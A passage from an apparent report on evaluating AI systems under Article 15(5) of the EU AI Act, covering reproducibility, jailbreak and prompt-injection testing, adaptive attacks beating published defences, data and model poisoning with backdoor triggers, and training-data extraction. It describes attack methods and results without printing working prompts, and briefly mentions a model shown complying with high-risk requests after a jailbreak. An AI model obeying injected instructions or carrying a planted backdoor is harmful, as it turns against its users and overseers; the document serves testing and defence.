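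### RAND's suggestions for reproducible tests

The Code defines reproducibility in almost the same words as an earlier working paper from the research organisation RAND, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, and that testers should carefully justify leaving it out. For instance, an interview study of how experts use a model can't be repeated exactly with the same people, because they have already learned from it.

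For the tests where reproducibility makes sense, Paskov and colleagues suggest that testers

- securely release the input data and the code
- release the random seed and the outputs of any step that others can't reproduce because it involves chance
- document the method, the test environment, the techniques used to get the best performance out of the model, and the statistical analysis
- document the hardware, the operating system and the versions of the software libraries.

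The experiments on rounding support including the last item, which might otherwise look excessive. Yuan and colleagues got different scores when they changed only the chips and the batch size, so the batch size belongs on the list as well.

Paskov and colleagues also ask for portability, meaning that different organisations can run a test on their own computers without rebuilding it. They mention Inspect, a free testing program from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), as a starting point. Shared software removes accidental differences between teams, but any error in it will affect everyone's results in the same way. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) extends the advice to every stage of a test, from design and implementation to execution and documentation. If testers record the settings only at the end, the host may already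 have changed them.

The Code's examples cover most of these items but do not name seeds or saved outputs. For hosted models, the saved outputs may be the most valuable item. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can generate its answers again, but an outside team with the original answers can still re-mark them, recalculate the error bars and check whether the published score was right.

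## Testing resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Repeated runs show how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for one wording that works and then uses it, so good average performance is a poor guide to how well the system will resist attack. Testers have to attack it themselves or recruit others to do it.

### From altered pixels to written instructions

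Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the attacks to guard against, and describes them as inputs meant to cause a "mistake". Both terms come from research on classifiers. Nolte and colleagues note that in this setting, the attacker's changes to a normal input are often too subtle for a person to notice.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections rarely look like this. The attacker usually writes new text that any reader can see. The "mistake" is also less clear. In a prompt injection, the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction from its user, which fits the wording reasonably well. In a jailbreak, the model's answer may be entirely accurate and a mistake only because it breaks the provider's own policy.

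Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a weakness is "AI-specific", as this part of the article requires, by asking whether it would disappear if a program that follows fixed rules replaced the AI model. A program that only counts years of experience in a CV would not be affected by a hidden instruction to rank the candidate first, so prompt injection is AI-specific under this test.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply, and whether it covers a jailbreak may depend on who is typing. A caseworker who jailbreaks a public authority's benefits chatbot is an authorised user. A claimant who does so through the public website is also allowed to use the chatbot, but she is not a party to the contract between the provider and the authority, and nobody authorised her to change how it assesses her. Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers instead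 to "malicious third parties". That wording emphasises intent rather than permission, but it still doesn't cover the caseworker.

General-purpose models raise less of a problem because the European Commission's *Recital 115* page does not limit who might circumvent a model's safety measures. According to the Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should test models, particularly before first putting them on the market, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders to do so.

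Testers should report jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, regardless of how the law treats them. A jailbreak typically threatens the public, for example by getting the system to produce instructions for a weapon, while a prompt injection typically harms the system's own user, whose files or money the attacker wants.

### The threat model

An assessment begins with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For a CV-screening tool, the attacker might be an applicant who wants an interview. She controls only her own CV and can submit it once per vacancy. But if the tool's provider offers a free trial, she can test as many versions as she likes there and submit only the one that worked, so the limit of one application hardly protects the employer.

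*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change in the input affects the output. An attacker with partial access sees the model's scores for possible next tokens. An attacker with the least access sees only finished answers, as most customers of a commercial chatbot do.

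They also follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker may know how the defence works. One defence they tested, MELON, runs an agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one, and flags an attack if the agent takes any of the same actions. With one open model, an automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the second run, and 95% of the time with it.

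*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with a different threat model. Attackers controlled part of one item that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do, but they could not follow up after the agent replied. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability. That seems too strong, because the rates average over all participants, and a skilled attacker with the same access would do better than average.

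### Choosing the attacks

Testing takes the least work with an existing, fixed set of attacks. Two sets from 2024 became standard. HarmBench contains harmful requests, such as for help building weapons or writing phishing emails, and a classifier grades the replies. AgentDojo gives an agent office, travel and chat tasks in simulated software and plants malicious instructions in the material it reads. Tests with a fixed set are easy to repeat, and every system faces the same attacks.

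A fixed set of published attacks also becomes less useful over time, because defenders can train on the attacks or tune a filter until it catches them all. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with no added defence. The attack never succeeded, so the test could not have shown any benefit from adding a defence. An automated search for new attacks then succeeded in 75% of the same cases.

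In human red teaming, people play the attacker and notice weaknesses that no program was built to look for, but they are expensive and their skill varies widely. Automated search imitates human attackers with a program that repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the system's response to each and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. Search methods differ mainly in how they propose attacks. Some calculate changes to the attack from the model's parameters, which Nasr and colleagues found unreliable for text. Others use a second language model to rewrite earlier attempts, or train that model to get better at attacking.

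An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or tunes it against the particular defence being tested. Either a person or a program can do this. The name of the method is therefore rarely enough to show whether an attack was adaptive. For example, a team that runs a standard search program without adjusting it to the defence has not tested against an adaptive attacker.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much adaptation changes the result. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had reported success rates for attackers near zero. For each they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed and adapted it. Most of the defences then let through more than 90% of the attacks:

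- Three defences add or rearrange instructions around the user's request. Attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time.
- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. One of them had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which rose to 96%.
- Four put a separate filter beside the model. Three of the filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
- Two, including MELON, rely on a check that the attacker does not know about. Both failed in most cases.

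More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 tries each. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the program had a single run. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

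The experiment shows that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and still give almost no protection against someone who studies it. A provider that reports only fixed-set results therefore leaves out the attacker whom Article 15(5) is about. The results do not show that every defence is worthless. Nasr and colleagues tested mostly research prototypes, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and they warn against using the figures to rank the defences.

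### Counting the attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempts}}$$

It means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets, because she needs to succeed only once. Her chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is pass@*k* again, seen from the attacker's side. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, it is

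$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. One provider could therefore advertise 1% while a competitor with an equally secure product reports 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks are harder to attack than others, so the success rate usually climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts, because the formula can badly overstate it when there are many.

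A tester who sees no successful attacks in 300 independent attempts can rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly three divided by that number, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Even this limit applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Three hundred failed attacks in English give no limit for attacks in Turkish, or for a method that someone invents next month. The accuracy tests could use a random sample of customers' questions, but nobody can randomly sample future attacks, because attackers will choose whatever works.

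### Deciding what counts as success

When an agent is attacked, a program can often check whether the harmful action took place, for example whether money left an account. Dziemian and colleagues did this in most of their scenarios. They also had a language model read the agent's final reply and score how well the reply hid the attack from the user, and they counted an attack as successful only if it passed both checks. They reasoned that users tend to read the final reply and not the long log of actions behind it.

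The second condition lowers the rates considerably. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts caused the harmful action and about half of those also stayed hidden, which gives the published 8.5%. Both figures are useful because Article 15(5) calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The 16% relates to prevention, and the share that stayed hidden relates to detection. Detection matters because a user who sees that the agent has sent her files to a stranger can still limit the damage, for example by changing her passwords.

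The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants in the contest could try an attack, look at the result and decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt, the figure Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% per submission.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge because the outcome is a text. A reply that starts helpfully and then gives useless or invented instructions is not a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm either. Testers usually leave the verdict to a classifier or a language model, which brings all the weaknesses of model judges. An automated attacker also optimises for the judge's score, so it may find texts that fool the judge instead of the system. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program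 learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Checking that the system still works

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore have to run the defended system on ordinary tasks as well, ideally including innocent requests that resemble attacks, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Nasr and colleagues measured both sides for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo:

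| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
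| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it stopped the agent from doing nearly half of its normal work. A provider that published only the results for fixed attacks could present both PIGuard and MELON as perfect. The filters might become less resistant if their makers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms, as customers would probably demand.

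These tests, too, must cover the product as sold. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where safety instructions precede each conversation, than through the programming interface without such instructions. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the programming interface therefore cannot rely on the website's results.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

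Dziemian and colleagues describe one of the largest public tests of prompt injection so far. Gray Swan ran the contest in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models acted as agents that used business software, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants saw the models under false names so that a company's reputation would not influence which ones they attacked.

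Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus 4.5 in 13, which is arguably more telling than the success rates. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the company that trained a model seemed to matter more than the model's general ability.

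Dziemian and colleagues then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks collected against a weak model will therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a single idea can work against products from competing companies.

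The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Dziemian and colleagues give an error margin of about 0.14 percentage points for agents using business software, but they calculated it as if every attempt were independent. Many were variations on one person's idea. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, though many products use it. When the researchers re-ran the attacks on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

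Success rates in attack contests also depend on who attacks which model, and when. The organisers of an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025 with 22 models, added OpenAI's o3 late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated o3's rate, presumably because participants had already had weeks of practice. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against one Gemini model succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that can only block text should not make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who attacked each version and the techniques they used.

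These published attack success rates for Opus 4.5 are thus all correct: 0.5% per attempt in the contest, 2.5% for the re-run attacks, and, in Gray Swan's other benchmark, 4.7% for one strong attack and 63% for a hundred.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now use a benchmark based on it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July that all allow the attacker 15 attempts:

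| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These figures can be compared because the benchmark and the number of attempts are the same. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models differ by a factor of two, so a product's resistance can change sharply if its provider switches to a cheaper version of the same model. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark. OpenAI followed in September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model it trained to resist attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

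Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers got through within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 5 as a browser agent, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), attacks of the same kind could still work in about 2% of similar scenarios.

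Companies' results are nearly impossible to compare without a shared benchmark. A VentureBeat survey of safety documents from the first half of 2026 found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work and reported rates for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on one kind, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published more results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content, where real attackers would place them.

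OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four fifths. These figures cover the model alone, without the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI adds. They do not show how much a determined attacker would achieve with many attempts, or how many of the answers would have been useful in an attack.

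### Why proofs stop at small changes

For image classifiers, testers do not have to rely on attacks alone. They can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. In one method, called randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p* (above one half) and the noise has standard deviation σ, the label cannot change as long as the attacker's total alteration stays below

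$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The reason is that a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most of the votes stay where they were.

The guarantee covers every attack of that size, including ones nobody has thought of, but the size is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, then *R* is about 1.16. An ordinary test image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so if an attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers a change of about 0.003 to each value, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

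Text has no comparable measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while two requests for the same dangerous recipe may not share a single word. Researchers can still prove that a system resists certain limited edits. Suppose a filter recognises a certain harmful request, and the system also runs the filter on every version of the incoming text with up to 20 tokens cut from the end. Nobody can then hide that request by adding up to 20 tokens after it, since one of the shortened versions will be the original. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21 tokens, or who rephrases the request so that the filter doesn't recognise it. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 20 tokens.

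A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, such as a changed label for a classifier. Failure is harder to define for generative AI, because whether a paragraph is harmful is a matter of judgement, and whether an instruction in an email is an attack depends on what the user wants. For example, a user may want her assistant to act on an email that says "Please forward this to the accounts department". Schneier holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

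### Limiting what an agent may do

Designers can get a different kind of guarantee by restricting what the model can do after an attack succeeds, instead of trying to make it recognise attacks. In plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, the agent plans from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. The model may read emails and web pages during execution, but nothing in them can add a step to the plan.

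Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's emails. The plan has two steps, fetching the emails and writing a summary, and the software blocks any other action. A hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger fails, however persuasive it is, because sending is not in the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their search experiment because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

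The same property limits what the agent can be used for. The agent cannot plan how to carry out a request such as "read my emails and do whatever is urgent" until it has read the emails. Nasr and colleagues note that these defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness, and they propose testing them on tasks where the next step depends on outside material. For such tasks, a designer can let the agent choose among a few permitted actions, but an attacker can then choose among them too. In one contest scenario, an agent sorted emails while the attacker tried to get it to mark a message about an important deadline as read, which an email-sorting assistant may well need permission to do.

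The guarantee also does not cover what the agent writes. If the CV-screening tool can only read a CV and return a score, an applicant cannot make it delete her rivals' files, but she may still manipulate it into giving her a higher score, which is the attack that matters to an employer. In the terms of Article 15(5), limited permissions can protect a system's "use" much better than its "outputs". They do little against a jailbreak, because the harmful text is the output and the attacker is the user whose request the system is meant to carry out.

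Even so, Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their contest that developers need such designs as well as better training, since the same attacks worked across many models. Testers can check much of the protection without guessing at future attacks. They inspect the list of permitted actions and confirm that the software enforces it. They also count how many of the customer's real tasks the restricted agent can still complete. The guarantee depends on that software, which can have bugs.

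### What the attacker's effort can show

Nasr and colleagues hold that an evaluation can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove it robust. OpenAI made a similar concession about a different kind of test when it revised the GPT-6 Astra system card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If this is right, a provider that reports a low attack success rate has shown mainly that its testers were not good enough.

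Security rarely means invulnerability. Manufacturers sell safes by the number of minutes an expert with tools needs to open them, and buyers find this number useful even though every safe can eventually be opened. Testers can also measure an attacker's effort, in attempts, hours or money. In the table of defences above, PIGuard raised the median number of tries before the first success from 13 to 46. The true increase is larger, because the median leaves out cases in which the search never succeeded. The Act requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which Nolte and colleagues take to mean that it does not require full resistance to every attack.

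The effort an attack takes is worth measuring, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. An attack that succeeds in six hours proves that six hours can be enough, but if it fails, a better attacker might still succeed in ten minutes. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, reports that about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks and none that worked universally. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots of the model complying with high-risk requests. The screenshots are weak evidence of how general his method was, but they show that even a large number of failed attempts is little assurance that the next attacker will fail.

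The effort needed to break a system can also drop suddenly after it has been measured, because once an expert has spent weeks finding a jailbreak, the next user only has to copy it. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break it in a day. That standard is sensible for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but it is probably too strict for a CV-screening tool, because few applicants would rent that much computing power to get an interview.

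So the effort figure is useful if it comes with a date, a description of the attackers and a plan for repeating the test. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) propose using assurance cases, which could include this information. In an assurance case, the provider sets out a claim, such as that the system meets Article 15(5), with the evidence for it and any counterclaims, and updates the argument as new attacks appear. They admit that engineers still have to build these arguments by hand, which is a burden when new attacks arrive every month.

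An entry for the CV-screening tool might read as follows (the details are invented):

> In October 2027, five paid testers who knew how our filters work spent 200 hours trying to get unqualified applicants onto the interview list by altering their CVs. They succeeded in 3 of 40 vacancies, the fastest after six hours. With the filters on, the tool placed 96% of ordinary applications in the same group as it had without them. We fixed the three weaknesses and will repeat the test with new testers in April 2028.

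An employer can weigh six hours of skilled work against what the job is worth to an applicant. If one of the three methods appears on a careers forum before April, the provider will have to repeat the test early.

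## Testing resistance to poisoned data and theft of information

Besides using jailbreaks and prompt injections on a system in use, attackers can tamper with the material a provider builds it from, or use the finished product to extract information it should keep private. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". It doesn't include poisoning of the databases a system searches, which matters for many generative products.

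| Attack | When it happens | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Suspicious documents in the training data, but often nothing unusual in the finished model |
| Model poisoning | Before the provider adopts a ready-made model or component | Differences from a trusted copy, if one exists |
| Retrieval poisoning | Usually after release, when someone adds a document to the searchable database | The false document in the search results, and its content in the answer |
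| Confidentiality attack | During use | Training text in the answers, or a suspiciously high probability for it |

### How many documents an attacker needs

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could realistically control.

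Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish when its input contained the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

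The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

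The study has limits. Anthropic itself describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes", and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is far simpler than secretly sending out a user's data, for example, and therefore does not treat 250 documents as proven sufficient for that.

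### What the 2026 experiments add

An attacker's text first has to get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would happen with comments planted on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The estimate comes from a simulation with one set of filters, so other companies' data may be more or less exposed.

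At least one such document has got into FineWeb, a public collection of training text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced it to one of the tools that some people run to feed junk to AI companies' web crawlers. Filters that judge surface quality did little to stop defective code from another tool. One filter let through 93.6% of it, although an audit found defects in about two thirds of the code it checked.

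Results differ on how much of poisoning's effect remains after further training. Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for one car brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but less than three points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Smaller models retained more of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with model size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7%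 of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%.

The results probably differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations affects a model's general opinions but teaches it nothing about a trigger that never appears in those conversations. Both experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so it is uncertain which trend continues at larger sizes.

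Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. In a single training run, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. A near-constant number of documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but a more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training probably needs more.

### Why tests of the finished model can miss a trigger

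Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents almost never ran the command when the trigger was absent, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. A tester could send such an agent 10,000 normal requests, see no failures, and still learn almost nothing about the backdoor, because none of the requests contained the trigger.

Guessing the trigger without a clue is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of just three tokens, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 30,000 years. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of fragments spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

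Scanners are designed to narrow the search for the trigger. One from 2026, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, relies on poisoned models memorising some of the poisoned data. It has the model generate text freely and checks the output for traces of the trigger.

The approach may work less well for triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. When the researchers let that model write freely, only one of 512 texts had anything to do with the backdoor. They did not run the complete scanner, but one text in 512 gives it little evidence to analyse. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, concludes that detection remains difficult and that developers need defences at every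 stage of the supply chain.

### What checks on origin add

A provider that knows where its data came from can prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text, and treat comments separately from the page they appear on, all without having to guess the trigger. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, because new text from users is more suspect than text that has been there for years.

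These checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker has to plant 25,000. That makes the attack much harder, but only a nearly perfect filter could rule it out.

Many providers never see most of the relevant data. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model can check the applications it uses for fine-tuning, but not the web pages the model's developer used. For those, it has to rely on the developer's records or limit what the tool may do. Hu and colleagues also recommend such limits, because a command that the software blocks does no harm, whatever triggered it.

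The same company may also download a model that someone has tampered with, which is called model poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to training data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that changing a small part of a finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can add a triggered behaviour. The company can use a digital fingerprint to check whether its file is identical to the one the publisher released, but this does not show that the publisher's file was clean.

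If the company has a trusted original, it can compare the two sets of weights. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference warrants investigation but doesn't prove an attack. The researchers likewise present their own screening method as a way to decide which models need a closer look, not as proof that a model is clean.

### Poisoned search databases

Systems that look things up before they answer are also vulnerable through the database they search, because an attacker who can add a document to it may change the answers without touching the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which a very small number of poisoned entries gave a high success rate. A poisoned entry can be just a false statement, for example about who qualifies for housing benefit, without the hidden instruction that a prompt injection needs.

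A poisoned document database is easier to test for than a backdoor. The tester copies the database, adds a false but clearly identifiable document, and asks questions on its subject. The tester then measures how often the search finds the document and, when it does, how often the answer repeats the falsehood. If the search finds it for 40% of the questions and the chatbot repeats it in half of those cases, 20% of the answers are wrong because of one document. If the search finds the document often, the operator needs stricter control over who can add documents or how the search ranks them. If the chatbot often repeats the falsehood after the search finds it, the model should probably compare several sources.

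The searchable database is not a "training data set", so this attack does not fit the Act's definition of data poisoning. Under Nolte and colleagues' test, it may not be specific to AI either, because an ordinary search page without a model would show claimants the same false document. The provider would still have to deal with it, because the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers any attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

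### Memorisation and extraction

Confidentiality attacks target information about the training data or the model itself, such as its weights. Most confidentiality tests for generative models concern the training data, which may include private messages, medical records or copyrighted books.

A model has memorised a text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, stress that a model can memorise a text even if no known prompt extracts it. A failed extraction therefore does not prove that the model has not memorised the text.

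In the standard test, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. The score is the share of passages for which this works. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead calculate how likely the exact continuation is:

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position *t*, given everything before it. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole passage has a probability of about 8% and should appear once in every 13 attempts.

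Tests that look only for exact copies of training text can miss a leak that any reader would recognise. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had no chance of producing one passage word for word, but an 86% chance of producing it with at most five small edits.

Tests with short passages can overstate how much training data a model has memorized, because a good model can often guess how a common sentence ends. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. It correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably guesses.

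They therefore propose comparing each suspect text with *N* similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. If *m* of those score at least as high as the suspect text, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + m}{N + 1}$$

and a small value is evidence of memorisation. To keep the risk of a false claim at 1%, the tester needs at least 99 comparison texts, none of which may score as high as the suspect text. For some books, this kind of comparison could show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could generate enough answers to see such a passage, so a privacy test should report memorisation and practical extraction separately.

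A model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that Comma, an open model, reproduced 0.9% of passages that appeared once in its training data and 48.5% of those that appeared at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages. An applicant's CV is therefore more likely to leak if she has posted it on a dozen job sites than if it appears only once.

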